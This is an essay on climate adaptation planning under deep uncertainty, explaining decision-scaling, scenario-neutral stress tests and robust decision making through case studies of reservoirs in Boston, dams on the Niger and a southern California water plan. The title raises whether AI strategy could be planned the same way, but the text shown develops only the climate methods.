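# Planning from decision thresholds under deep climate uncertainty, and whether AI strategy can do the same

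## Why some climate planners stopped starting from projections

Climate adaptation includes enlarging a city's reservoir, raising a coastal town's sea wall and switching crops. Reservoirs and sea walls stand for decades, so the people who pay for them have to plan for conditions that nobody has yet observed. Usually, scientists first project the future climate, engineers then work out what it would do to the reservoir, and managers choose a response. Since about 2000, a number of researchers, many of them in water management and policy analysis, have worked in the opposite direction. They first establish what would make the reservoir fail, and only then turn to climate models. Their methods are known collectively as decision making under deep uncertainty. People who plan for advances in artificial intelligence also have to act on conflicting forecasts, which raises the question of whether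 they could plan the same way.

### The chain from emissions to impacts

Researchers call the usual procedure the top-down approach. The analyst starts with one or more scenarios of future greenhouse-gas emissions and runs a global climate model, a computer simulation of the atmosphere and oceans, under each. The result is a climate model projection, which is the climate the model produces if emissions follow that path, not a forecast with a known record of success. Global models use a coarse grid and have biases in their rainfall and temperature, so the analyst corrects the biases and "downscales" the output to the scale of a river basin. A hydrological model then turns rainfall and temperature into river flow, and a model of the dams, pipes and users turns river flow into shortages and costs. The *Fourth Assessment Report* (2007) of the IPCC, the United Nations panel that reviews climate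 research, describes this as the standard approach and says that it dominated the studies in the panel's earlier reports.

Each step in the chain can be done in several defensible ways, so the results vary. Brown, Ghile and colleagues (2012), in *Decision scaling*, observe that they can range from a future in which a water manager need do nothing to one that requires very costly investments. A manager who builds for the second future wastes the money if the first arrives, while one who does nothing runs short of water if the second does. Building for something in between may produce a dam that is unnecessary in the first future and too small for the second.

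If the manager knew the odds, they could use ordinary decision analysis, weighting each outcome by its probability and picking the option with the best average. In *Characterizing Climate-Change Uncertainties for Decision-Makers*, Lempert, Nakicenovic and colleagues (2004) argue that climate change often rules this out because it involves deep uncertainty. This means that decision-makers do not know, or cannot agree on, at least one of the following: the right model of the system, the probabilities of the model's inputs, or the values by which to rank outcomes. All three problems can affect a reservoir. Hydrologists may favour different models of the same river, nobody has a record from which to calculate the odds of a given emissions path in 2070, and a city, its irrigators and its anglers will not agree on what a cubic metre of water is worth. The IPCC, for example, published 40 emissions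 scenarios in 2000, produced with six computer models, and declined to say how likely any of them was.

Some IPCC contributors wanted experts to estimate the missing probabilities, because they thought politicians would otherwise make up odds to suit themselves. Lempert and colleagues reply that expert estimates may not prevent this, since decision-makers will find most credible whichever distribution fits their existing values and priorities. A wrong distribution may also concentrate money on the wrong danger. They add that the twenty-first century may differ from the twentieth as much as the twentieth did from the nineteenth, which makes past frequencies a weak basis for policy.

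### How much of the future an ensemble covers

Running many climate models, or many versions of one (an "ensemble"), does not solve the problem. *Confidence, uncertainty and decision-support relevance in climate predictions* (Stainforth, Allen and colleagues, 2007) explains why the spread of the results cannot be treated as a measure of what could happen.

Their main illustration uses 408 versions of a single model with different parameters, the settings that represent processes too small for the model's grid, such as cloud formation. For each version, the modellers doubled carbon dioxide from its pre-industrial level and calculated the change in winter rain and snow over the Mediterranean basin. The results ranged from a 28% fall to a 20% rise, so a planner there could not tell from them even whether winter rain and snow would increase or decrease. Eight-year averages of the same quantity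 also varied over a range of about 17% across 49 runs that differed only in their starting conditions.

Stainforth and colleagues call the interval from −28% to +20% a "lower bound on the maximum range of uncertainty". The modellers had tried only some parameter values and few starting conditions, and every version of the model lacked processes known to matter, including the carbon cycle. Further experiments should therefore widen the interval, and the driest run in the ensemble does not show the worst that could happen. Adding models from other research centres helps less than one would hope, because their builders read the same textbooks and journals and face the same limits on computing power. Several models can therefore agree because they share an error.

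Treating the share of runs with a given outcome as its probability is equally unsafe. Stainforth and colleagues give the example of a parameter for the speed at which ice falls through clouds. A modeller could instead enter its inverse, the time the ice stays up, and get identical physics. Suppose the speed may lie anywhere between 0.5 and 2 units. If the modeller samples speeds evenly across that range, a third of the runs have a speed below 1. The inverse also lies between 0.5 and 2, but if the modeller samples it evenly, two thirds of the runs have a speed below 1. The share doubles only because the modeller expressed the same physical property in a different way.

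Weather forecasters avoid these difficulties because they can check thousands of forecasts against the weather that followed. Climate modellers can't do this because they are extrapolating to a state of the planet that no one has observed, and they replace each model long before the decades it describes arrive. Stainforth and colleagues therefore consider it futile to weight models by how well they reproduce the recent past. They make a partial exception for global average temperature, where much simpler calculations support the results, and they think models are valuable for showing what might happen and why. Their argument is now almost twenty years old, and modelling groups have since added many of the missing processes, but adding them does not solve the problem of checking. Ensembles also stayed small. Daron and Stainforth (2013) judged that two international collections of model runs,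 CMIP3 and its successor CMIP5, probably contained too few runs from varied starting conditions to describe even the models' own climates.

### Asking which climates would change the decision

A planner who accepts all this still has to decide about the reservoir. Brown and colleagues propose asking which climates would favour one action over another, and whether those climates are more or less likely than the rest. This replaces the question of what the future climate will be, which is hard because it has countless possible answers.

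A traveller with a job interview at 9:00 can take a bus or a train. The bus is cheaper and arrives at 8:40 if the road is clear, while the train arrives at 8:30 whatever the traffic. Arriving by 9:00 is the performance threshold, the minimum acceptable outcome. The decision threshold is the point at which conditions change the preferred choice, here a traffic delay of twenty minutes. The traveller doesn't need to forecast the exact delay, only to judge whether one of more than twenty minutes is a serious possibility that morning. The decision threshold also depends on having an alternative. If the railway closed, the traveller would still need to arrive by 9:00, but there would be no decision threshold because no amount of traffic would change the choice.

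For a water utility, the performance threshold might be 95% reliability, the planning standard in Brown and colleagues' illustration. The decision threshold is then the change in rainfall and temperature at which reliability drops to 95% and enlarging the system becomes the better option. (Brown and colleagues use "decision threshold" for both.) People set the performance threshold by convention or negotiation. In a study of the Great Lakes, for example, different groups of lake users had their own limits on acceptable water levels, only some of which were based on economic losses. Planners have to work out the decision threshold by analyzing the system and the available options.

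The new question is easier for climate science to answer. Models that cannot reliably predict rainfall in one valley in 2060 may still provide useful evidence on whether it will fall by more than a third, if a third is what matters. How much this helps depends on where the threshold lies. If the climates that would cause failure are far from anything that models or past records suggest, or if almost every source points to them, the planner has an answer. If the threshold falls in the middle of the projections, the original difficulty returns. At this last stage, Brown and colleagues do use projections to estimate probabilities, which is in tension with the warning about counting runs. They present the results as subjective weights on risks that the analyst has already found by other means.

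Analysis that starts from the system or the decision in this way is called bottom-up. The IPCC noted in 2007 that authors used "top-down" and "bottom-up" to refer to geographical scale, the order of subjects or the level of government, and mixed these meanings freely. Climate Change in Australia's *Approaches to Climate Change Impact Assessment*, a government guide, uses a simpler criterion, which is where in the chain the analysis begins. Even with this criterion, two quite different kinds of research are called bottom-up.

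"Bottom-up" can refer to two kinds of climate analysis. One is the stress test, in which an analyst models a reservoir or levee and runs the model under a wide range of conditions, regardless of how likely they are, to see where it fails. The other is the study of why some people suffer more than others from the same weather. A researcher might interview farmers in a river delta and find that those without secure title to their land cannot borrow to rebuild after a flood. Such work can reveal harm that a stress test would miss, since a reservoir model that contains no households cannot show which households go without water. But it does not usually yield a threshold to compare with a projection. The methods that follow are stress tests, so "bottom-up" from here on means analysis that starts from a system or decision, finds the conditions under which it fails, and only then assesses how likely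 those conditions are.

### Where the idea came from

The practice of starting from a plan's weak points predates these climate applications. *Assumption-Based Planning* (Dewar, Builder and colleagues, 1993) describes a method developed for the US Army at RAND, an American research institute. The Army's long-range planners had been extrapolating trends up to thirty years ahead, but after the Cold War no single future seemed likely enough to plan for. In the RAND method, planners list the assumptions behind an existing plan. They count an assumption as important if its failure would force significant changes to the plan, which makes it similar to a decision threshold. They then ask which important assumptions could fail within the planning period, and choose signposts, which are events or thresholds that would show an assumption becoming more vulnerable. Finally, they define "shaping" actions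 to influence whether an assumption fails and "hedging" actions to prepare in case it does. Dewar and colleagues offered no proof that plans made this way turn out better. They wrote that nothing done in the short term could prove a planning method, and pointed instead to the Army planners who had found it useful.

In *An Environmental Risk Assessment/Management Framework for Climate Change Impact Assessments*, Jones (2001) had researchers and local stakeholders agree on critical thresholds. In his example, a farm has an annual cap on irrigation water, and the threshold is the point at which the crops need more than the cap allows. Jones used projected ranges of climate change to calculate the probability of crossing that threshold. He called this probability conditional because the full range of uncertainty behind the projections remained unknown. The threshold came from the farm, but, as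 Brown and colleagues remark of such risk-based methods, the analysis still used projections at the start, which limited the risks an analyst could find.

Three years later, Lempert and colleagues sharpened the contrast between the customary procedure, which they called "predict-then-act", and the alternative, "assess-risk-of-policy". They showed how the two would use the same computer runs. Suppose an analyst simulates a policy thousands of times with randomly chosen inputs. Under predict-then-act, the analyst reports a probability distribution of the results. Under the alternative, the analyst separates the runs where the policy did well from those where it did badly, and looks for what the bad ones have in common. Decision-makers can then seek a cheap hedge against those conditions or knowingly accept the risk.

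This second procedure also uses probabilities, but only at a late stage, to show which beliefs would favor one policy over another. An analyst might report that policy A beats policy B whenever climate sensitivity, the eventual warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide, is more likely to be above 3.5°C than below it. People who disagree about the exact probabilities can still use that result, because they only need to judge which side of 3.5°C is more likely. Lempert and colleagues admit that this procedure is in many respects more subjective than predict-then-act. Analysts choose the models, the ranges of inputs and the candidate policies, and a policy may look robust because they left out a case in which it fails. Lempert and colleagues also grant that predict-then-act is probably more useful where science can set firm bounds on a problem, or where few hedges exist. The approach grew into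 robust decision making (RDM), which tests strategies over many simulated futures. *Robust Decision Making (RDM)* (Lempert 2019) lists assumption-based planning among the method's ingredients.

By the end of the decade, the disagreement extended to research funding. Many scientists were calling for large investments in climate modelling, often arguing that society could not adapt well without better predictions. The book chapter *Climate prediction* (2009) quotes one author as saying that adaptation in advance "often depends on the accuracy of regional climate and impact projections". Dessai, Hulme and colleagues (2009) responded in *Do we need better predictions to adapt to a changing climate?* that society can adapt effectively without accurate and precise predictions, and must, because prediction has limits. Hawkins and Sutton (2009) argued, by contrast, in *The Potential to Narrow Uncertainty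 in Regional Climate Predictions* that investment in climate science could reduce the uncertainty about regional climate over the next few decades. Freeman, Groom and Zeckhauser later showed in a theoretical model, in *Better Predictions, Better Allocations*, that informative signals about climate impacts lead to better adaptation decisions and raise welfare.

A planner can accept that last result and still side with Dessai and colleagues. Better information has value whenever it could change a choice, but that does not mean the choice should wait, or that the information will be good enough when it comes. *Climate prediction for adaptation* adds that the users who most want long-term predictions are the ones who need the greatest accuracy from them, which is a problem for those who would wait. Lempert (2025), in *Supporting Climate-Related Decisions Under Uncertainty*, goes further and holds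 that the quest for predictions can be counterproductive and sometimes dangerous. The limits of climate models do not establish this stronger claim on their own; it needs evidence that people who relied on predictions made worse decisions.

In *Robust adaptation to climate change* (2010), Wilby and Dessai turned the argument into a procedure for practitioners. As Brown and colleagues describe it, planners begin with the climate variability and change they have already observed, then check whether the measures that deal with it would also work under a set of narratives about the future climate. The procedure left the link back to the projections loosely defined, which Brown and colleagues addressed in 2012 with a method called decision-scaling.

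## Decision-scaling: from a failure threshold to the climates that cause it

Decision-scaling follows the bottom-up order in three steps: setting a threshold, stress-testing the system, and using projections to weight the climates that the test has sorted. The name refers to this order, in which the decision determines the spatial and temporal scale at which analysts process climate data. Some bottom-up methods had left out projections, but Brown and colleagues wanted to use projections without letting them limit which dangers an analyst could find.

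### From a threshold to a map of climates

Much of the first step takes place in meetings, where analysts ask the people who run or depend on a system which past droughts or floods caused trouble, and how badly the system would have to perform before they would change something. If the analysts can estimate costs and benefits, the threshold may be a benefit-cost ratio of one, below which a project's costs exceed its benefits. For a wetland, whose benefits are hard to price, the people concerned have to set the limit themselves. The analysts then build a computer model that turns weather into the chosen measure of performance, or use one that the water utility already trusts.

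The second step is the stress test, in which analysts test the system against every climate that seems even remotely plausible. They can generate tens of thousands of years of artificial weather with a statistical model, or shift temperature and rainfall up and down in regular steps. Brown's *Decision-scaling for Robust Planning and Policy under Climate Uncertainty* reports that analysts tested more than 16,000 climate futures for the Great Lakes of North America, whereas top-down studies often evaluate a system under only a few.

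Running a full chain of river and reservoir models for each climate takes a lot of computing, so the analysts look for a shortcut, the climate response function. It has the form

*Y* = *g*(*v*)

where *Y* is the system's performance over a long period, at least 30 years, and *v* is a small set of climate statistics, such as average temperature and average annual rainfall. The analysts try out different statistics and keep those that best explain the performance in the stress test. If *Y\** is the performance threshold, the climates for which *g*(*v*) falls below *Y\** form a failing region on a map with temperature on one axis and rainfall on the other. The edge of that region is the decision threshold. When planners are comparing several projects, the map has a region for each project, covering the climates in which that project does best.

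Brown points out that if the system barely responds to climate, or if one project is best everywhere on the map, nobody needs to study the future climate any further. The map also stays valid when modelling centres release new climate models, because the analysts didn't use projections to calculate it.

### Weighting the climates

If the map does not settle the matter, the planner needs some idea of which region the future climate will fall in. Decision analysis has a standard formula for this. Let *d* be an option, *s*₁, *s*₂ and so on the possible climate states, and *L*(*d*, *s*ᵢ) the loss from choosing *d* if state *s*ᵢ occurs. The expected loss, or risk, of the option is

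*r*(*d*) = Σᵢ *L*(*d*, *s*ᵢ) × Pr(*s*ᵢ)

and the planner chooses the option with the smallest *r*. Losses are often hard to put in money, so Brown and colleagues offer a simpler version in which the loss is 1 if the system misses its threshold and 0 if it does not. For a city that leaves its reservoir as it is, the formula becomes

*r*(no action) = 1 × Pr(failing climate) + 0 × Pr(safe climate) = Pr(failing climate)

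The risk of doing nothing is now simply the probability of the failing region, which people without technical training can discuss directly.

The 0-or-1 loss discards information. It treats a reservoir with 94% reliability as the same failure as one with 60%, and it leaves out the cost of taking action. Brown and colleagues then compare the two probabilities and favour the decision that suits the likelier climate. That rule is sound only if building something unnecessary is as bad as failing to build something necessary. Suppose an enlargement costs $100 million and would prevent a shortage costing $1 billion. Based on expected loss, it is worth building whenever the chance of a shortage exceeds 10%. At 15% the city should build, even though the safe climate is almost six times as likely as the failing one. The method does not require the 0-or-1 loss, and Brown and colleagues say that analysts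 can use a continuous one.

The probabilities are a harder problem. Ideally, the planner would start with a prior belief about each climate state and revise it in the light of the projections, using Bayes' theorem:

Pr(state | projection) ∝ Pr(projection | state) × Pr(state)

The first term on the right measures the models' skill, or how often they would project a failing climate if one were coming. Suppose a planner thinks a failing climate is 30% likely and the models then project one. If they project failure in 80% of the cases where it is coming and in 20% of those where it is not, the planner should raise the 30% to 63%. If they project failure half the time either way, the planner should stay at 30%. Climate modellers, unlike weather forecasters, have no checked forecasts to calculate these rates from, and the historical record is too short to show how well the models capture man-made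 changes in average climate. Without the skill term, nobody can calculate the revised probability.

Brown and colleagues therefore use a subjective probability. They count every model run as an equally likely future, so if 4 of 40 runs land in the failing region, that region has a probability of 10%. They restrict the count to variables and scales for which the models have reproduced the twentieth-century climate reasonably well, and they see the result as a possible tie-breaker. Stainforth and colleagues' warnings about counting runs still apply. But because the map is made before the runs are counted, a planner who rejects the count can still use the map and weight it with expert judgement or evidence from ancient climates. Brown found that some stakeholders distrusted artificial weather generated from historical records, while others distrusted climate models altogether. He recommends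 showing them which sources of evidence favour which decision.

### A reservoir system for Boston

Brown and colleagues illustrate the method with a simplified version of the Quabbin and Wachusett reservoirs, which supply metropolitan Boston and have 255 billion gallons (0.96 cubic kilometres) of usable storage. They set demand at 300 million gallons a day, the system's safe yield, which is the amount it can dependably supply. The usable storage equals more than two years of demand, so the system can withstand a dry summer but is vulnerable to a series of dry years. The performance threshold is the 95% reliability mentioned earlier, meaning a 95% probability of delivering all the water demanded in a given period. Brown and colleagues chose this threshold themselves, but say stakeholders should set it in a real study.

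For the stress test, they generated 50,000 years of artificial inflows and cut them into 1,000 segments of 50 years. Average annual inflow alone explained 98% of the variance in reliability between segments. Because the fit was so close, they could express reliability as a function of climate. They calculated inflow from temperature and rainfall with existing statistical equations for rivers in the northeastern United States, then calculated reliability from inflow.

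The resulting surface is nearly flat over a large range of climates, so moderate changes hardly affect the supply. It drops steeply where strong warming coincides with little additional rain. Warming causes more water to evaporate from soil and plants before it reaches the river, and the extra rain there is too small to make up for the loss.

Brown and colleagues then placed 39 model runs on the map, all based on the same IPCC emissions scenario, A1B. They averaged each run over four periods of about 25 years between 2000 and 2100. In every period, the median reliability was well above 95%, a few runs fell below the threshold and one fell far below it. The estimated probability of a failing climate was under 15% in every period, equivalent to at most five runs.

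The runs that brought the reservoirs close to the threshold or below it combined moderately high warming with little extra rain. The hottest runs stayed above it, so they must have had enough rain to compensate. Analysts who can do only a few runs often pick the most extreme ones, assuming that these bracket the possible impacts. Here, a planner who took the hottest run as the worst case would have missed the climates that the reservoirs could not cope with.

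Brown and colleagues conclude that the projections don't justify immediate action, but that planners should continue to consider the outlying run because an unlikely climate is still possible. They also warn against reading the numbers as a forecast for Boston. Actual demand had fallen well below 300 million gallons a day, which makes the example too pessimistic. Other simplifications may make it too optimistic. The analysts ignored the additional evaporation from warmer reservoirs and held the year-to-year variability of inflows at its historical level. Longer sequences of dry years would lower reliability even if average inflow stayed the same.

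That last assumption also limits what the 98% can show. All 1,000 segments came from a single statistical model of the river, so they differed from one another mainly by chance. The figure shows that average inflow determines reliability as long as droughts keep their historical pattern, but it is not evidence about a climate in which that pattern changes. The 15% is based on only one emissions scenario, so it leaves out uncertainty about emissions. Brown considers the choice of scenario fairly unimportant before 2050, but two of the four periods come later.

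### Testing one safety margin on many rivers

British hydrologists developed a closely related method for testing the safety margins in flood defences. Government guidance from 2006 told designers to add 20% to peak river flows to allow for climate change, anywhere in Britain and for any date between 2025 and 2115. Prudhomme, Wilby and colleagues (2010), in *Scenario-neutral approach to climate change impact studies*, set out a way to test such an allowance. They separate the hazard, meaning the change in climate, from the vulnerability, meaning how strongly peak flows in a particular catchment (the area that drains into a river) respond to it. They first calculate the response to a wide range of climate changes, then place the climate projections within that range and count how many would raise peak flows by more than the allowance. In two contrasting catchments, 20% was enough for most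 of the projections for the 2080s, but not for some regional ones.

However, in a larger study for the government, *Regionalised impacts of climate change on flood flows*, Reynard, Crooks and colleagues (2009) applied the same changes in climate to 155 catchments and concluded that the 20% allowance was no longer precautionary, because it did not cover most of the changes in flood flows. They also found that a catchment's properties influence its response, which supports regional allowances. Later in this work, Prudhomme, Crooks and colleagues (2013), in *Climate change and river flooding*, used 4,200 combinations of changes in rainfall, temperature and evaporation to sort British catchments by sensitivity. Broderick, Murphy and colleagues (2019) did a similar analysis for Ireland in *Using a scenario-neutral framework to avoid potential maladaptation*. Catchments that store little water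 were more sensitive to a stronger contrast between wet and dry seasons, so a single national allowance could lead to defences that are too weak in some places and needlessly strong in others.

Scenario-neutral analysis and decision-scaling both calculate the system's response first and bring in the projections second, a resemblance that Brown and colleagues acknowledge. Both end with a count of model runs, but they differ in the line the analyst draws on the map. Prudhomme and colleagues start from an existing safety margin and report the share of projections that would exceed it, which is what a regulator with one rule for many rivers needs to know. In decision-scaling, the line separates the climates in which one option is better from those in which another is, which suits the owner of a single system.

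### Dams on the Niger

The World Bank commissioned a decision-scaling study of a much larger system, the Niger River in West Africa. Nine countries share its basin, all among the thirty poorest in the world. They were planning three large dams, Fomi, Taoussa and Kandadji, along with a major expansion of irrigation.

In May 2010 representatives of these countries met in Ouagadougou to set the thresholds. Brown recounts that limits in hectares of irrigated land or kilowatt-hours of electricity meant little to them. They agreed instead that losing 20% or more of what the dams would deliver in the present climate was unacceptable. The analysts ran the river authority's own model with flows ranging from 10% above the historical average to 30% below it, and found that most performance measures changed almost in proportion to the flow. Average temperature and rainfall over the whole basin predicted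 the flow well, so the analysts could use the climate models at a coarse scale, where their results are more credible, and skip the downscaling.

Grijsen, Tarhule and colleagues (2013), in *Climate Risk Assessment for Water Resources Development in the Niger River Basin*, give the response function for the river's annual flow:

change in flow (%) = 2.5 × change in rainfall (%) − 0.75 × change in temperature (%)

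The basin's average temperature is 26.6°C, so each degree of warming reduces the flow by about 3%. Across 38 projections for 2050, an average warming of 2.1°C reduces the flow by 6% and additional rain adds back 4%, for a net loss of about 2%.

Hydropower is an example of how they turned this into a probability. Electricity production falls by 20% when the flow falls by 16%. For 2030, the projected changes in flow average −2%, with a standard deviation of 7 percentage points. A fall of 16% is two standard deviations below that average, so its probability is about 2% if the projections follow a normal distribution. For 2070, the average is +1% and the standard deviation is 13 points, which gives a probability of about 10%. Because the average projection becomes slightly wetter, this fivefold increase in risk comes entirely from wider disagreement among the models.

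Grijsen and colleagues put the chance of an unacceptable loss by 2050 or 2070 at between 5% and 15% for hydropower, navigation and the seasonal flooding of the Inner Delta, a large wetland in Mali. Irrigated farming would hardly suffer, because water-sharing rules give it priority. But they found a 100% chance that dry-season flows would fall below the minimum needed to keep the river alive. The plan called for so much irrigation upstream of the delta that the river would only just meet this minimum with each hectare's water needs at the time. Crops need more water in a warmer climate, and an increase of 5% would use up the remaining margin. To prevent this, the irrigation scheme would have to take about 6% less water in the dry season, which it could do by raising its efficiency, then under 30%, by two percentage points. *Bottom-up climate risk assessment of infrastructure investment in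 the Niger River Basin* (Ghile, Taner and colleagues, 2014) likewise reports low to moderate risks for most measures and the highest for environmental flows.

This is a strong result for the method because it depends little on the projections. Almost any warming would cause the shortfall, and the analysts found it by examining the plan.

The study's economic results show why performance thresholds and decision thresholds should be treated separately. Grijsen and colleagues calculated the economic rate of return if flow were 20% lower throughout the project's life. For Kandadji, it drops from 13.5% to 12.4%, still above the 12% that the World Bank required. For the full programme, which includes some smaller hydropower plants without large reservoirs, it drops from 13.0% to 11.3%. They describe the economic effects as mild to moderate, but a lender who applied the 12% rule to the whole programme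 would no longer approve it. If the programme's return falls linearly with flow, it reaches 12% when flow is only about 12% lower. A planner who used only the workshop's limit of a 20% loss in performance would have missed this.

### Where decision-scaling goes wrong

*Climate stress testing for water systems* (Fowler, McMahon and colleagues, 2024) describes stress testing as an increasingly prominent approach in water planning. The method has also spread to other fields. *Climate Risk Assessment* (Brown and Ray, 2016) adapted decision-scaling for US military bases, after a pilot at four installations that covered water supply, energy costs, training and fire management. In this version, analysts begin with a quick screening and a simple sensitivity test, and run the full stress test only if those show that climate matters.

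The response function may fit badly. Brown and colleagues give the example of short floods in small basins, which depend on local storms. They see a bad fit as a useful warning, because a large programme of climate research would not help the decision if climate and performance were not strongly related. But a bad fit can also mean the analysts chose the wrong statistics. Annual rainfall may be almost useless for predicting flash floods that depend heavily on how much rain falls in an hour. Even when the form of the function is right, its numbers may be uncertain. On the Niger, Grijsen and colleagues found the effect of temperature hard to estimate. When they replaced the 0.75 in their formula with 1.25, the projected flow in 2050 fell by another 4%, twice the original net loss.

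A harder error to notice is leaving the decisive variable off the map. Culley, Armstrong and colleagues (2025), in *Limitations and best practice for bottom-up climate risk assessments*, reviewed published studies and found that most vary only a few climate variables, usually annual averages and the seasonal pattern. The studies rarely include others, such as extreme rainfall or the difference between day and night temperatures, and most do not properly justify their choice. Culley and colleagues think it unlikely that so many different systems are all most sensitive to average climate. They use a farming example to show how testing so few variables can misjudge the risk and lead planners to adapt in the wrong way.

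Reynard and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which a regional climate model projected less annual rainfall by the 2080s for 14 of 15 British catchments. Projected floods still became more frequent in eight of the 15, probably because the pattern of rainfall changed. An analyst whose map showed only annual rainfall could have predicted fewer floods for rivers where the experiment projected more.

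Culley and colleagues recommend first running a sensitivity analysis on many kinds of climate change, then building the stress test around those that affect the system most. They also suggest comparing the results with a conventional top-down assessment. If projections fed through the full chain of models produce failures where the map shows none, the map probably lacks a variable. This check works only if the climate models represent the missing variable reasonably well. Brown and Ray warn that projections have the least skill in what matters most for risk, such as floods, droughts and extreme heat. An analyst may therefore identify the right variable and still have no good evidence of how much it will change.

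The final count is also flawed because climate models are not independent. Some share computer code, and others come from the same institution. Suppose four versions of one model project a climate that causes failure and six unrelated models project a safe one. Counting all ten separately gives a 40% chance of failure, while counting the four versions as one model gives one in seven, or 14%. Counting separately can also understate the risk, if the related models are the ones that project a safe climate.

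*The effects of climate model similarity on probabilistic climate projections* (2015) found that treating related models as independent made the range of likely climate change look too narrow in all seven US regions studied, and also shifted the average in some. For one region, the study estimated a water utility's risk of shortages by mid-century. Ignoring the relationships between models had understated the likelihood of large climate changes, and correcting for them significantly altered the estimated risk. Such corrections matter most for systems that fail only in unusual climates, as in the Boston example, where the entire estimate of failure came from five or fewer runs.

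## Robust decision making: testing strategies over many futures

A decision-scaling map usually shows only climate. A water plan can also fail because a recycling plant opens years late, a neighbouring supplier cuts its deliveries or more people move in than expected. In robust decision making (RDM), analysts take a strategy that someone already favours and test it against many such uncertainties at once.

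### The cycle and the framing table

*Making Good Decisions Without Predictions* (Lempert, Popper and colleagues, 2013) describes a cycle of four steps. First, decision-makers and the people affected agree on their goals, the choices open to them and the uncertainties that matter. Second, analysts run a computer model many times, testing one strategy in one future each time. Third, they mark the runs in which the strategy missed its goals and use a statistical algorithm to find a short description of the futures in which it fails. Finally, everyone compares the available strategies, weighing each one's cost against the failures it would prevent. If none is good enough, they use the description of those futures to design a better strategy and repeat the cycle.

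RAND analysts record the first step in a four-part table. The uncertainties (X) are outside the decision-makers' control, and the policy levers (L) are the actions they could take. The relationships (R) are the model that connects uncertainties and levers to results, and the measures (M) are the results people use to judge a strategy. The same item can belong in different parts depending on who is deciding. For example, the price of imported water is an uncertainty for a town that buys the water and a lever for the company that sells it.

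Lempert (2021), in *Decision Support for Wicked Problems*, distinguishes two ways of using a model. In the familiar way, modellers gather everything they know into a single model, check it against reality and then use it as a stand-in for the world. In exploratory modelling, which is how the model in this table is used, they work out what follows from a set of assumptions, without treating any set as the best. For example, an analyst might ask what would happen if rainfall fell by 10% and a recycling programme missed its target. The answer is useful even if nobody knows whether either will happen.

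Exploratory modelling can work with less certain inputs, but the model still has to represent the system correctly. If it overestimates how quickly an aquifer refills, every run contains the same error, however many futures the analysts try. They can guard against this by running several competing models.

### A water plan for southern California

The Inland Empire Utilities Agency sells water wholesale in a fast-growing area east of Los Angeles. Lempert (2008), in *Long-Term Water Management Under Climate Uncertainty*, gives its population as 800,000, with perhaps 300,000 more to come by 2025. Slightly more than half its water came from a local groundwater basin and about a third from imports. Under its 2005 plan, the agency would raise groundwater use by 75% and recycle more than six times as much wastewater. It had not considered climate change, and RAND researchers offered to test the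 plan as part of a project for the US National Science Foundation. The framing table looked roughly like this:

| Part | Inland Empire |
|---|---|
| Uncertainties (X) | Temperature and rainfall; how much rain seeps into the groundwater basin; how climate change affects imports; whether the agency meets its recycling and groundwater goals; water use in new housing; future costs |
| Levers (L) | Store more water for dry years; speed up recycling; refill the basin with more stormwater and recycled water; help customers use less; do these things now or later |
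| Relationships (R) | A computer model of the area's water supply and demand |
| Measures (M) | Cost of supplying water, plus cost of shortages |

For the climate, the team started with projections from 21 global models under one emissions scenario. Between 2000 and 2030, the projected summer warming ranged from 0.1 to 2.1°C, and the projected change in winter precipitation ranged from −19% to +8%. Groves, Yates and Tebaldi (2008), in *Developing and Applying Uncertain Global Climate Change Projections*, explain how they turned such ranges into many sequences of local weather while preserving many statistical properties of the historical record. As in the Boston example, the test reveals little about a climate in which the pattern of droughts itself changes.

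The researchers first tried two more conventional methods, which they compared with RDM in workshops for managers, elected officials and local residents. For the first, they built four scenarios by combining a wetter or drier climate with success or failure in meeting the agency's goals. There were no shortages in the wetter climate, but in the drier one they occurred in 19% of years if the agency met its goals and 42% if it missed them. For the second, they attached probabilities to the futures and calculated a 7% chance of a shortage if the agency met its goals. *Embracing Uncertainty* (Raucher and Raucher, 2015), a collection of case studies for water utilities, reports that the participants rejected this figure early on because they did not believe the probabilities behind it.

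### Where the plan failed

RAND's *Identifying and Reducing Climate-Change Vulnerabilities in Water-Management Plans* (2008) describes the results of the RDM analysis, in which the team tested the 2005 plan in 200 futures. For each future, the team calculated the present value of the cost of supplying water until 2040 plus the cost of any shortages. They priced a shortage at what the agency would probably pay for extra imports in a drought, about two and a half times the usual import price. The plan failed if the total exceeded $3.75 billion, 20% more than the agency could expect to pay if all its planning assumptions held. In one hot, dry future, supplying water cost $3.4 billion and shortages cost another $1.9 billion.

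The plan failed in nearly 120 of the 200 futures, but this does not imply a 60% chance of failure, because all 200 had declining precipitation and earlier runs had shown that the plan coped well with an unchanged or wetter climate. The team had also chosen the futures to cover the plausible combinations of assumptions efficiently, not in proportion to their likelihood.

Six factors varied between the futures, and the algorithm linked high costs to a combination of three. In that combination, precipitation fell by at least 10%, the share of it reaching the groundwater basin fell by at least 3%, and climate change reduced imports more than expected. The recycling and groundwater goals, which had made so much difference in the four scenarios, were not among the three. In their 2013 summary, Lempert and colleagues conclude that the plan should do reasonably well unless all three conditions occur.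 That conclusion is too reassuring, because the three conditions explain only 70% of the high-cost cases, according to Lempert's 2008 slides. About 36 expensive futures remain unexplained, so an agency that waited for all three conditions before acting could still face high costs.

### Acting now or later

The team then compared nine strategies over the same 200 futures. One was the existing plan, and four others added some combination of the levers immediately and then stayed fixed. In the remaining four, the agency would monitor its supply reserve, which is how much more water it could obtain than people wanted. If the reserve's five-year average fell below a set level, the agency would capture more stormwater and promote more efficient use.

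| Strategy | Futures costing over $3.75 billion, out of 200 |
|---|---|
| Existing plan, never changed | nearly 120 |
| Existing plan, updated if reserves fall | about 30 |
| More dry-year storage and faster recycling now, updated if reserves fall | 25 |
| All improvements now | almost none |

Most of the improvement came from allowing the plan to change. The agency could begin with the projects it had already chosen and still avoid three quarters of the failures. In the model, though, the agency always notices the falling reserve and acts on it. Real managers might have to find the money and win over residents first, and each year of delay would push the number of failures back towards 120. *Identifying and evaluating robust adaptive policy responses to climate change* (2010), a follow-up study of western water agencies, calls adaptive strategies "an obvious solution in principle".

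Doing everything at once removed nearly all the failures. The agency also expected many of the local measures to be cheaper than imports, so acting early would have saved money as well as reducing the risk. Constraints that are harder to put in dollars, such as staff time and political capital, held the agency back. Lacking better data on these, the researchers ranked the strategies by how difficult they would be to carry out. The case therefore shows clearly how to find a plan's weaknesses, but it is a poor test of how to weigh an expensive hedge against them.

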